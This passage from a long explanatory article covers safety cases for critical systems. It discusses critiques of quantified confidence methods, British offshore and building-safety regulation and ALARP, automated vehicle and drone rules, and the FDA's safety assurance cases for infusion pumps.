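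Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each paper's own example, to check that they understood the technique. They then changed the example and looked for an implausible result, keeping the original weights and formulas where they could so that nobody could blame the result on a bad choice of settings. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 techniques. The lack of a counterexample for the other three does not mean that they passed, because two had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could replicate and the third had one that did not suit the purpose.

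One counterexample to a Dempster-Shafer technique by Ayoub and colleagues uses an argument that engineers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced all 21 of a system's hazards. Graydon and Holloway replaced the good evidence about hazard 20 with evidence that was almost certainly inadequate. They then described the same system differently, treating the first 19 hazards as one.

| Version of the argument | Support for the top claim | Uncertainty |
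|---|---|---|
| Good evidence about hazard 20 | 0.801 | 0.099 |
| Inadequate evidence about hazard 20 | 0.765 | 0.096 |
| Inadequate evidence about hazard 20, with hazards 1 to 19 merged | 0.079 | 0.868 |

The technique accepts an argument when support is well above uncertainty, so it accepts the second version despite the missing evidence. It rejects the third version even though the system and the evidence are the same, which means an engineer could change the verdict by renumbering the hazards.

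Another counterexample uses a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues. In the original example, the argument is that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B, and an assessor who is 85% confident that the hazard list is complete gets 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway raised the 85% to 99.9%, confidence in safety rose only to 90.0%. When they lowered it to 0.1%, meaning that the assessor was almost certain the list had missed something, confidence in safety was still 86.4%.

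A technique by Nair and colleagues can give a very high score to a list of hazards produced and checked by two engineers well known to be incompetent. Its criteria include whether an independent person checked the list and whether there is information about the staff's competence, and a record of their incompetence counts as such information.

Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody has shown these techniques are good enough for deciding which critical systems to use, though they do not say that the underlying mathematics is wrong. They suggest testing whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The last test would be difficult, because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

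### What the defenders reply

Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique may be accurate in most cases and fail only in unusual ones, but showing this would take studies of typical analysts and typical arguments. A defender of these techniques could also say that unaided judgement is no better, and the low agreement between the two reviewers in the study of fallacies gives this some support. But Graydon and Holloway think a number is riskier than an equally uncertain opinion in words, because readers are likely to trust the number more.

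In reply, Rushby accepts the results but disputes how widely they apply. In slides for a talk, Rushby (2017) suggested that the techniques failed because they treated a safety case as a collection of evidence and did not account for its logic. The 21-hazard example fits this explanation well. Good evidence about the other hazards outweighs bad evidence about one, but the claim that engineers have dealt with every hazard is false if they have missed any.

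Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, go further and say that their method avoids the NASA counterexamples. Its calculations vary with how much the subclaims depend on one another, and include limits like the 50% and 95% above. They apply probabilities only to arguments that reviewers have already judged sound.

The reply works for hidden gaps in the evidence. If a claim needs all its subclaims, confidence in it cannot exceed confidence in the weakest. An assessor who gives the claim about hazard 20 a probability of 5% can have at most 5% confidence in the top claim, however good the other evidence is. The same rule covers the incomplete hazard list, provided that the list's completeness is a subclaim. A reviewer checking for soundness should have rejected either argument before anyone calculated confidence in it.

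Merging hazards is a harder problem for any method that multiplies probabilities. If an assessor gives each of 19 independent claims a probability of 80%, the probability that all of them are true is 1.4%. If the assessor merges them into one claim and looks at the same evidence, they may naturally say 80% again. The assessor has then been inconsistent, because the merged claim means the same as the 19 separate ones together and must have the same probability. But a team that has seen only the merged version has no reason to notice.

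### Two methods from 2026

Researchers have continued to develop these calculations. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) uses Bayesian networks, and two papers from 2026 use subjective logic.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for turning a whole GSN diagram into a calculation. Each goal, assumption and item of evidence gets an opinion made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Each link gets two opinions, one on how far to believe the upper claim if the lower one is true and one on how far to believe it if the lower one is false. Whoever builds the argument also has to specify whether a strategy needs all its subgoals, offers alternatives, or strengthens one claim with several sources of evidence.

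A small invented argument illustrates the rules, with a belief of 0.95 assigned to each supporting link. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because some belief is lost at each link. More realistic evidence lowers it to 0.74, with disbelief at 0.05 and uncertainty at 0.21.

This deals with part of the NASA criticism. When a claim needs all its subclaims, the rules multiply the opinions about them, so good evidence about one hazard cannot hide bad evidence about another. But some confidence is lost at each link, so an author who adds an intermediate level to explain the reasoning more carefully will tend to get a lower score. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their rules assume independent evidence, which is often untrue, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset. They leave this problem to future work. They have not tested whether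 different assessors would reach similar results, or whether the results predict anything.

In the other paper, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Herd, Heinemann and colleagues update the confidence figure while the system is in use. They simulated a car that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In testing, its software had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.956 in the claim about its performance. During the simulated drive, a monitor processed ten frames at a time and recorded a violation whenever the software missed at least half of the nearby cones in a frame.

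Simply adding new observations to the old ones would make the figure slow to react. Ten failures in a row would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.952. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore add a penalty that immediately moves some belief to disbelief when a violation occurs. In the simulation, belief fell when the software missed cones and recovered slowly afterwards.

This is a sensible way to design an alarm, and good results elsewhere cannot hide a violation. But the penalty deliberately departs from the usual rules for updating probabilities, so it is hard to say what a belief of 0.9 means after several violations. The monitor also received the position of every cone from the simulator. A real car cannot detect which cones it has missed and would need an indirect sign of trouble. Neither of the 2026 papers cites the NASA study. A method that runs during operation could at least collect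 the data for one of the study's proposed tests, which checks whether low confidence comes before accidents or near misses. But Herd, Heinemann and colleagues have so far shown only how the confidence figure behaves in a simulation.

### Judging soundness first

Most practitioners do not quantify their confidence in an assurance case. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, recruited through their own professional contacts. All 19 relied on some kind of review, and 12 used defeaters. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of such methods, and one had a positive opinion. Some thought that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Others did not know how to use the result. For example, they could not tell whether 0.82 was enough to put a system into service, or whether 0.87 would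 be. The one supporter had found that experts were better at correcting a rough initial estimate than at producing one.

The same supporter's company had written safety cases for several releases of its product before it began searching for doubts systematically. The search found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, about 12 of them hard to fix. These figures come from one person's account. Still, engineers can work on a list of specific problems, and they could not have located those problems from a lower confidence score.

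Bloomfield and Rushby likewise put soundness first and calculate probabilities only afterwards. They use the probabilities mainly to assess remaining doubts and for less critical systems, where a developer may reasonably accept lower confidence to save effort. The absolute figures mean little, but they are useful for comparing versions of an argument.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives an example of such a comparison, using invented probabilities. The claim is that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Multiplying the probabilities gives 17% confidence. Settling a doubt about detection in the developer's favour would raise this to 25%, while settling one about the shutdown procedure would raise it to only 20%. The doubt about detection is also more likely to prove justified and easier to investigate,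 so the team should start there. The more cautious method, summing the doubts, doesn't help the team choose in this example because it gives zero confidence in all three cases.

Small doubts still add up when reviewers judge soundness first. If they accept each of ten necessary claims at about 95% confidence, they may be only 60% confident in the whole argument. This is the best reason to do a rough calculation even when nobody trusts the inputs. The calculation can show that a standard of evidence that seems strict for one claim is far too weak for 200, and that the case needs stronger evidence or independent backups.

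When a decision depends on a number, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend including it in the argument. The pump's maker might claim that the clamp fails on fewer than one use in 1,000. Supporting that claim at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, along with subclaims that the tests resembled use on a ward and that the meter was accurate. Reviewers could then challenge the tests, the subclaims and the calculation like any other part of the case.

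## Regulators that require a safety case

An oil platform in British waters may not start work until a regulator has accepted its safety case. The rule came from the Piper Alpha inquiry and is now set out in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. Later amendments extended the Regulations to carbon storage and hydrogen production at sea. Few other regimes specify as fully who writes the case, who checks it and what happens when it fails.

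### Offshore oil and gas

The operator of a production platform writes the safety case, while the owner writes it for an installation that does not produce oil or gas, such as a mobile drilling rig. The law calls either of them the duty holder. A duty holder can hire a contractor to run the platform but remains responsible for it. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a guide for inspectors, tells them to challenge any company that denies having control merely because someone else manages the installation day to day.

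The case must contain enough detail to demonstrate that:

- the company's management system will keep it within the law and keep its contractors under satisfactory control;
- people sufficiently independent of that system audit it;
- the company has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
- it has assessed how likely and how serious those accidents would be, and has taken or will take suitable measures against them.

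A major accident includes a fire, explosion or loss of well control that could kill or seriously injure someone, major damage to the structure, and serious environmental harm resulting from such events. An offshore safety case must include the completeness claim that every major hazard has been identified, which was easy to leave out of the infusion pump's argument. The evidence for this claim need not be conclusive, because HSE reads "demonstrate" as "show" rather than "prove" and tells inspectors to use professional judgement instead of extensive scrutiny.

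In a separate check of the equipment, the duty holder lists the parts of the installation whose failure could cause a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one, and appoints an independent verifier to examine them. The verifier looks at designs, certificates and work in progress, tests equipment where appropriate, and reports what needs fixing. Verifiers may not examine anything they have been responsible for. The duty holder must record any reservations the verifier has about the list or the inspection scheme. The duty holder still chooses the verifier and alone has the legal duty to run an effective scheme.

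The operator of a new production platform must submit the safety case at least six months before starting, and the owner of a rig at least three months before moving it into place to work. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator, a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator, reviews the case. Its *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out the procedure, which begins with a quick review in the first 15 days. A manager can then send back a case that has little prospect of acceptance. Specialists next read the parts that concern them and raise formal issues. The duty holder has to answer these, and a specialist can return an answer they find inadequate. A separate decision-maker accepts or rejects the case by day 180 for a production platform and by day 90 for other submissions.

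HSE describes acceptance of a safety case as a matter of professional judgement that "does not mean that the installation is safe". An acceptable case contains the required information, makes its demonstrations adequately, and includes a plan to correct any significant breach of the law on major hazards that it reveals. A demonstration is inadequate if, for example, the hazard analysis is too weak to support decisions about risk, or if further measures to reduce risk are reasonably practicable. HSE wrote this guidance for the 2005 version of the regulations, which still applies in places such as estuaries and sea lochs. It regards the principles of the two versions as broadly the same.

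HSE also acknowledges that its assessors do not verify a case when accepting it, but rely on what the duty holder has told them. For this reason, it treats a deliberately misleading case as a serious offence. Inspections and the independent verifier are supposed to catch any differences between the document and the platform.

An installation's duty holder must revise its safety case before any "material change", and the revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it. Moving a production platform to a new site is always a material change. For other changes, the duty holder has to judge whether they are material, and the *Health & Safety* page of OEUK, the offshore industry's trade body, acknowledges that this can be hard. The page quotes official guidance that a material change is likely to be one that alters the basis on which the regulator accepted the case, and this can include a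 change in management as well as in equipment.

The duty holder must also review the whole case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* recommends including people who neither run the installation nor maintain its case. The regulator can order an extra review if it suspects that the case no longer matches the installation. This power is useful because assessors' instructions for revisions do not require them to reassess anything they accepted earlier, so an old mistake in an unchanged part of the case may go unnoticed until the duty holder's own reviewers find it.

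If the regulator wants changes, it can direct the duty holder to make them, giving reasons and at least 28 days. If the new version is still not good enough, the regulator can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating. It can also prohibit operation directly when it considers the measures against major accidents insufficient. For anyone who operates without an accepted case, HSE's starting point is an improvement notice, but inspectors should consider prosecution.

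Departing from the procedures in an accepted case is an offence, but duty holders have a defence if following them would have been worse for safety and there was no time to revise the case. HSE tells inspectors to enforce the rule only over significant matters. Without that restraint, duty holders could best protect themselves legally by writing vague cases that committed them to very little.

### What "as low as reasonably practicable" requires

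Most of these judgements depend on the ALARP test, which comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The court held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. The duty holder must therefore sometimes pay for a precaution that an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject, and must justify any refusal.

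HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives the example that spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Most real decisions are less clear-cut, and inspectors usually settle them without any calculation, by asking whether the company follows recognised good practice. A company that takes a different approach must show that it is at least as effective. So even under goal-based regulation, much of the work is comparing a plant with a standard that others have already agreed.

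Calculation comes in where good practice is missing or does not fit. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant with a one in 100,000 chance of exploding in any year. An explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. At the 2003 values HSE uses, which put a death at £1,336,800, these casualties come to about £37 million. Over the plant's 25-year life, the chance of an explosion is about one in 4,000, so the benefit of eliminating it is

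£37.1 million ÷ 4,000 ≈ £9,300.

HSE then multiplies this by a disproportion factor. It uses 10 for an accident this serious and thinks a higher factor unlikely, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

The factor used to judge gross disproportion is a convention. According to HSE, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and HSE has no formula of its own. Its nuclear specialists started from figures presented to the Sizewell B inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

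The larger uncertainty is in the accident rate. If the plant's real chance of exploding were one in 10,000 a year, the company would have to consider spending £930,000 instead of £93,000. Such a rate is too low to measure by counting explosions. HSE partly allows for this by noting that inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and it is not persuaded when a cost exceeds the limit by less than that. It also does not let a company use a calculation to avoid good practice, or to justify poor engineering or an intolerable risk.

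HSE also checks the costs a company claims, since the company has an incentive to inflate them. If an oil company loses production while workers fit a new safety system to a platform, HSE lets it count only the cost of the delay, because the oil is still in the field and the company can sell it later.

The measures needed to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) differ between installations. A measure that is reasonably practicable on a new plant may be grossly disproportionate on an old one, where fitting it could mean rebuilding much of the site. Two platforms with quite different risks can therefore both satisfy ALARP.

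### Nuclear, rail, defence and high-rise buildings

Other British regimes use the same idea, but they differ in how much a rejection hurts.

| Sector | Legal basis | Author | Reviewer | If the reviewer rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Conditions of the site licence, under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 | Licence holder | The licence holder's own independent assessors, then the Office for Nuclear Regulation | The regulator can withhold permission, so the plant or the change cannot go ahead |
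| Rail | Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 | Train operator or infrastructure manager | Office of Rail and Road | The company gets no safety certificate or authorisation and cannot operate |
| Defence | Ministry of Defence policy and contracts, with separate rules for military aircraft | Contractor for the equipment; the Ministry for its use | The Ministry, often with an independent auditor; the Military Aviation Authority oversees aircraft | The Ministry can refuse the equipment or keep it out of service |
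| High-rise homes | Building Safety Act 2022 | The "principal accountable person", often the freeholder or a management company | Building Safety Regulator | The building gets no certificate and may face enforcement, but residents normally stay |

Rail is only partly a safety case regime today. Train companies had to write full safety cases from 1994, around the time of privatisation, but the 2006 regulations replaced these with certificates based on the company's safety management system. Engineers still write safety cases for signalling equipment, under a European standard.

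The Ministry of Defence buys, uses and largely regulates defence equipment, so the reviewer of a safety case often wants the equipment as much as the author does.

The newest regime followed the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. It covers residential buildings in England that have at least seven storeys or are at least 18 metres high. The principal accountable person must assess the risks of fire spreading and of structural failure, and summarise the safety case in a report. They apply for a building assessment certificate when the regulator tells them to.

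The regulator had refused 658 of the 1,012 applications it had decided, or 65%, and approved 354, according to figures it released under freedom of information law on 19 May 2026 and relayed by the blog Brocade. *What the early refusal rates tell us about safety cases*, an undated page by the consultancy Cascade Risk, reports 567 decisions with 73% refused, and enforcement action in more than half of the refusals. If those are earlier figures from the same series, as the smaller total suggests, the regulator refused about 55% of the applications it decided between the two counts, so applicants may be learning.

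Success rates varied widely by type of applicant. Social housing providers succeeded about half the time. Companies run by residents did much worse. Resident management companies succeeded in 18 of 96 decisions, and "right to manage" companies, through which leaseholders take over the running of a block, in six of 37. Local authorities succeeded in just 36 of 182, so amateurs struggling with an unfamiliar document cannot be the only reason for failure. The figures do not show how many safety cases were bad, because an applicant can also fail on other duties the certificate covers, such as keeping residents informed.

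Brocade puts the number of registered buildings at 13,699, which means the regulator had decided on about 7% of them two years after it began calling buildings in. At that pace, a first decision on the rest would take roughly another 26 years. According to *Building safety update* (2026), by the law firm Penningtons Law, the regulator will respond by starting with organisations responsible for several buildings and giving small resident-run blocks more time and help. It will also introduce simplified criteria, clearer guidance and possibly a fast track for applicants it has already refused. The duties have not changed, and accountable persons still need a safety case report.

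Refusing to accept a safety case is also a weaker sanction here than offshore. A rig without an accepted case stays in port, but thousands of people already live in these towers, and moving them out would certainly cause harm, while the risk it would avoid is uncertain. The regulator can therefore seldom use the case to keep a building closed and has to use it to get repairs made.

### Automated vehicles

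Regulators of self-driving cars have little established good practice to rely on, and manufacturers cannot list every situation a car will meet on the road. This makes an explicit argument that the car is safe attractive. The best-known guide to writing one is UL 4600, a voluntary American standard that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting.

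UL 4600 requires a safety case for a vehicle that operates without human supervision, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no road test. Most of the standard consists of prompts, which list things the case has to address, such as degraded sensors, road users who break the rules, out-of-date maps, careless maintenance and passengers who behave foolishly. Some prompts are compulsory, while for others the developer may explain why the item does not apply. The lists in effect collect known defeaters so that each developer doesn't have to rediscover them.

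The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether claims in the case remain true on the road. For example, if a case includes the claim that the car always leaves cyclists at least a metre of room, the developer would record every pass closer than that. A run of close passes would refute the claim even if no cyclist had been hurt, and the developer would have to find out which part of the argument was wrong. This reveals errors sooner than waiting for accidents, but it works only for claims that somebody thought to make and can measure. A car that fails to detect a cyclist may also fail to record the close pass.

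An assessor independent of the people who wrote a safety case must check that it conforms to UL 4600. Conformity means that the case covers the required subjects with reasons and evidence. The standard leaves the developer and governments to decide how safe the vehicle has to be.

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules has included the safety case in international requirements. Under its 2024 guidelines on automated driving, authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management system, assess its safety case, test the vehicle on a track and on real roads, and then monitor it in use. Each check partly makes up for the limits of the others. For example, a track test can include only a few situations, while a safety case can cover many but may not match the car. The forum scheduled a June 2026 vote on binding rules that take the same approach. These rules come in two forms because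 European countries and others approve vehicle types before sale, while the United States lets manufacturers certify their own.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the level of safety that UL 4600 leaves open. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services before then. Under the existing official code of practice for trials, organisations should prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version. The "careful and competent" standard is easier to understand than a failure rate but harder to test. Careful drivers have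 so few fatal crashes that a fleet would need to cover an enormous distance to show that it had fewer, and the same statistical problem limits the testing of aircraft software.

Federal regulators in the United States have relied on acting after automated vehicles are on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which contain few requirements for how a computer should drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports, investigates and can order recalls. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which independent assessors would have examined developers' safety cases. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill introduced in early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case.

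California requires permits to test autonomous vehicles and to operate them commercially, so its Department of Motor Vehicles can refuse a company before it starts. In April 2025 the department proposed rules that would require applicants to submit a safety case. These rules would be closer to the offshore model than anything in federal law, but the department would need staff who can judge a safety case.

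Aurora, a company that develops self-driving trucks, published its *Safety Case Framework* in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five subclaims support it: the vehicle is safe when everything works, it is safe when something fails, the company finds and corrects safety problems as they arise, the vehicle copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. The framework divides each subclaim further in a diagram much like GSN.

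The main objection to Aurora's published framework is that it contains claims and almost no evidence. It includes Aurora's aim of showing that its trucks are safe when a sensor fails, but not which failures Aurora tested, how often the truck handled them or what result would have been good enough. The framework is the outline of a safety case by Defence Standard 00-56's account of evidence and argument. Critics can still check it for missing subclaims, and other developers can borrow from it. But Aurora decided for itself when the full case was complete, and Texas did not require a permit when the company began driverless deliveries there in the spring of 2025.

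Within weeks, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. The truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, had asked for this because of prototype parts in the vehicle, and Aurora maintained that the person was not necessary for safety. Outsiders could not judge which company was right because the evidence was private.

### Drones and the cost of free-form arguments

On 23 April 2025 the UK Civil Aviation Authority replaced free-form safety cases for riskier drone operations with the UK Specific Operations Risk Assessment (UK SORA), which is based on a method that an international group of aviation regulators developed. These operations, such as flying beyond the pilot's sight, need individual approval, whereas people can fly small drones under standard rules. Applicants for approval used to write an operating safety case, which described the organisation, the aircraft and the risks in the applicant's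 own way.

The method starts with a score for the risk to people on the ground. In the international version, a drone up to a metre across, flying at no more than 25 metres a second, scores 4 over land with fewer than 500 people per square kilometre and 6 over a town with 10,000 per square kilometre. The applicant can lower the score with approved measures, such as a parachute. A second score covers the risk of hitting other aircraft. A table then converts the two scores into one of six levels. With little other air traffic, a ground score of 4 leads to level III and a score of 6 to level V. The level determines how reliable the drone, the crew's training, the maintenance and other safeguards must be, and how strong the evidence for each must be.

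The Authority wanted more consistent decisions, quicker handling of a growing number of applications, and a method that other countries would recognise. The free-form case was weak on all three. An inspector had to work out how the argument was organised and whether it left anything out before judging whether the evidence was good enough. Two operators with the same drone and plan could submit quite different documents and receive different questions. Under UK SORA, the inspector already knows the argument and can concentrate on the evidence.

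The regulators have written the safety argument once, as a pattern, and each applicant fills in the details of their own operation. This saves much work when hundreds of operators want to do similar things. But, as is usual with patterns, any error is repeated. If the table underestimates a danger, every approval that relies on it has the same fault, and an applicant who has followed the steps correctly has little reason to look for it. An unusual operation may also fit the categories badly.

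The effort needed for review thus depends largely on how many cases there are and how much they have in common. There are only a few hundred offshore installations, and they are large and differ from one another. Each can justify months of specialists' time, and a common template would miss much of what makes each one dangerous. Drone flights, by contrast, are numerous and alike. Blocks of flats are closer to drone flights in number, but many have individual defects hidden in their walls, so simplified criteria could speed up reviews but miss those defects.

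## The FDA and infusion pumps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a safety case for infusion pumps but does not require one. It began asking for these cases, which it calls "safety assurance cases", in April 2010 because pumps kept failing. Over the previous five years it had received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps, including more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). These reports do not establish that the pumps caused the harm, but manufacturers also recalled pumps 87 times in those years. Fourteen of the recalls were Class I, the category for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

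The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) traced many of the problems to poor design. Some pumps gave false alarms or failed to sound an alarm when something went wrong. Batteries failed early, casings broke in ordinary use, and some pumps gave off sparks or caught fire. One pump had a fault called "key bounce", which sometimes made it register a single press of the zero key as two. Some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms, and entering pounds instead of kilograms more than doubles a dose based on weight. The faults occurred in many makes and types of pump, and the FDA had found that dealing with them case by case did not stop them from recurring.

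### Clearance by comparison

Most infusion pumps reach the American market through a "510(k)" submission. The manufacturer picks a similar device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and must show that the new pump is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the pump.

In March 2024, the FDA cleared Baxter's Novum IQ infusion pump (FDA, 2024), which Baxter had compared line by line with its earlier Spectrum IQ. The new pump delivers up to 1,200 millilitres an hour instead of 999, weighs twice as much, and automatically ejects a clamp that users of the older pump had to remove by hand. Baxter used functional tests and studies of people using the pump to argue that the change to the clamp raised no different questions of safety.

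Under such a comparison, a new pump can share a dangerous flaw with its predicate and still be equivalent to it. The comparison also encourages people to consider each difference separately. The FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a paper justifying the extra paperwork to the White House budget office, says that manufacturers typically analysed how a change affected the part they had changed. A safety case already covers the whole device, so revising it is more likely to reveal effects elsewhere. The paper also says that reviewers would probably miss important information if nobody set out the differences systematically.

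A pump manufacturer that submits a safety case still has to meet the same legal test, which is to show that its pump is as safe as an older one. A British platform operator, by contrast, has to show that it has taken every reasonably practicable measure against major accidents. The FDA's paper described the safety case as showing that the pump is "comparably safe", but the final guidance said the case should show that the pump "adequately addresses hazards", which is closer to the British test.

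### What the FDA recommends

The FDA published the final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, in December 2014. Its reading list includes works that shaped British and American practice, among them Kelly's thesis, Weinstock and Goodenough's paper on medical devices, and Defence Standard 00-56.

The FDA defines a safety assurance case by the usual three elements, claim, argument and evidence, and wants the argument to address how much confidence the evidence deserves. Manufacturers may use any notation, but those who invent their own format should add a summary to help the reviewer. The case should also specify who will use the pump and under what conditions. The "system" includes the pump, the tubing, any connected network, the room, the patient and the nurse.

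The FDA wants an argument that the manufacturer has dealt with the causes of four hazards:

| Hazard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Infusion delivery error | The right drug at the wrong time, in the wrong amount, to the wrong patient or into the wrong part of the body |
| Incorrect therapy | The wrong drug |
| Biological or chemical contamination | Unintended contact with a substance, or an unintended reaction to one |
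| Traumatic injury | Burns, cuts, electric shocks, air in the bloodstream and similar injuries |

These are so broad that most of the work is finding the causes. The FDA gives examples from eight sources: operation, environment, electricity, hardware, software, mechanics, biology and chemistry, and use. The examples range from memory leaks to pets and vermin damaging a pump at home. One is a user requesting too many extra doses, so a manufacturer working through the lists would probably have noticed the danger in the invented pump whose button had no limit. The FDA calls the lists a framework and expects each manufacturer to look for further causes in its own design.

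A separate argument should show that this search was complete and accurate, covering the techniques, the procedures and the results. The FDA calls this a "confidence case", and it resembles the confidence arguments that Hawkins favours. The manufacturer should also trace each hazardous situation to at least one control and show that the control works in the final design. The controls also need analysis, because a protective action can start too early, start too late or last too long. For example, a circuit that stops the motor to prevent an overdose could also cut off a drug that is keeping a patient's blood pressure up.

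FDA reviewers use data from pumps already on the market to check the arguments, and the agency suggests that manufacturers do the same before they submit. If a maker argues from bench tests that its battery is reliable, but hospitals have reported many failures of the same battery in an earlier model, the reviewer has a specific reason to doubt the tests. This check works best for pumps that resemble older ones, because a new mechanism has no record in hospitals and its safety case has to depend more on the maker's own tests.

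*Final Guidance* (2014), an article in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, noted that the final version of the FDA's guidance appeared to soften the expectation that manufacturers would always conduct clinical studies. The FDA now recommends a clinical study when simulated use cannot support the safety argument, for instance because the pump's technology differs from that of the predicate device.

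### How far the recommendation reaches

In FDA guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. In 2010 the FDA planned to turn the draft guidance into a regulation that would have required manufacturers of both new and existing pumps to follow the recommendations or do something equivalent, but the final guidance is not binding.

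A manufacturer still has good reason to follow the FDA's guidance, since the FDA also decides whether to clear the pump. The FDA can also inspect the factory before clearance and refuse to clear the pump if it finds serious problems. This power comes from statute, so it applies whether or not the manufacturer has submitted a safety case.

The guidance covers only infusion pumps in class II, the middle of the three risk classes for American medical devices. (Recalls are numbered in the opposite order, with Class I the most serious.) It covers ordinary hospital pumps, pumps that let patients request pain relief, insulin pumps and pumps for liquid food. Pumps that are part of a class III system go through a different approval process. For pumps covered by the guidance, the FDA recommends a safety case even when the manufacturer is only modifying an older model that never had one.

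### The pilot

The FDA tried out safety assurance cases on 30 pump submissions received between April 2010 and August 2012. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, manufacturers took more days to answer the agency's questions, but the FDA cleared more pumps and manufacturers withdrew fewer submissions. The FDA's own review time did not change significantly. The agency's summary gives no figures for these results.

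It also describes no control group of similar submissions from the same period without safety cases. If the FDA compared the 30 with earlier submissions, several other things had also changed. In April 2010 the agency wrote to pump manufacturers about design faults, urged them to meet its staff early and offered to check their software before they submitted. It held a workshop that May, and from November 2011 it inspected all 20 registered manufacturers. Any of these could have led to better submissions. Manufacturers with weaker pumps may also have decided not to submit them once they heard about the new demands, which would have raised the success rate.

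The pilot shows that manufacturers could produce safety cases and that the FDA could review them without taking much longer. To find out whether the safety cases caused the other changes, the FDA would have had to request them from only some manufacturers, preferably chosen at random, and even then 30 submissions would have given only a rough answer.

None of the four outcomes measures harm to patients. More clearances might mean that the pumps were better, or that the documents were more persuasive. A manufacturer that took longer to reply might have been correcting a dangerous fault or only redrawing a diagram. It would be better to compare the number of injuries, for the same amount of use, between pumps with and without safety cases.

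### Poor early cases and disputed costs

The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* reported the FDA's view that manufacturers' first attempts at safety cases had not been particularly successful. Richard Chapman, who headed the branch that reviewed pumps, said that preparing safety cases was slowing submissions, according to The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*. This is compatible with the pilot's finding on review time, because the extra work fell on the manufacturers.

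The amount of extra work is disputed. The FDA's draft listed 56 possible hazards, and the agency first allowed one hour for each. A commenter objected that engineers would have to return to each hazard at several stages of development, and the FDA doubled its estimate to 112 hours, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2014). Another commenter then estimated 560 hours for an experienced team. A third had surveyed pump manufacturers and reported an average of 12.83 months of one person's work, with a maximum of 36. At 160 hours a month, that average is about 2,050 hours, or 18 times the FDA's estimate.

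The FDA kept its figure. It said that the survey did not define a month's work, and that the 560 hours included work manufacturers already had to do under other rules, such as gathering development data. In the FDA's experience, much of the effort went into identifying hazards and finding ways to control them, which the law already required.

This is a fair reply for a manufacturer that has done all of that work well and only has to write down the argument. But the FDA introduced safety cases because it thought many manufacturers had not done the work well. A company that finds a gap while writing its argument has to go back and fill it, which is probably the most valuable and most expensive part of the exercise. The FDA's cost estimate of $7,280 per case also looks low. It multiplies the 112 hours by a wage based on marketing managers and lawyers, although much of the work is engineering.

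In 2017 the FDA stopped separately estimating the burden of preparing a safety case because, it said, its estimate for 510(k) submissions already included it (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2017). The form attached to Baxter's 2024 clearance gives that 510(k) estimate as 79 hours on average. The FDA had once allowed more than that for the safety case alone, but simpler devices, whose 510(k)s need no safety case, bring the average down.

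### Recalls since 2014

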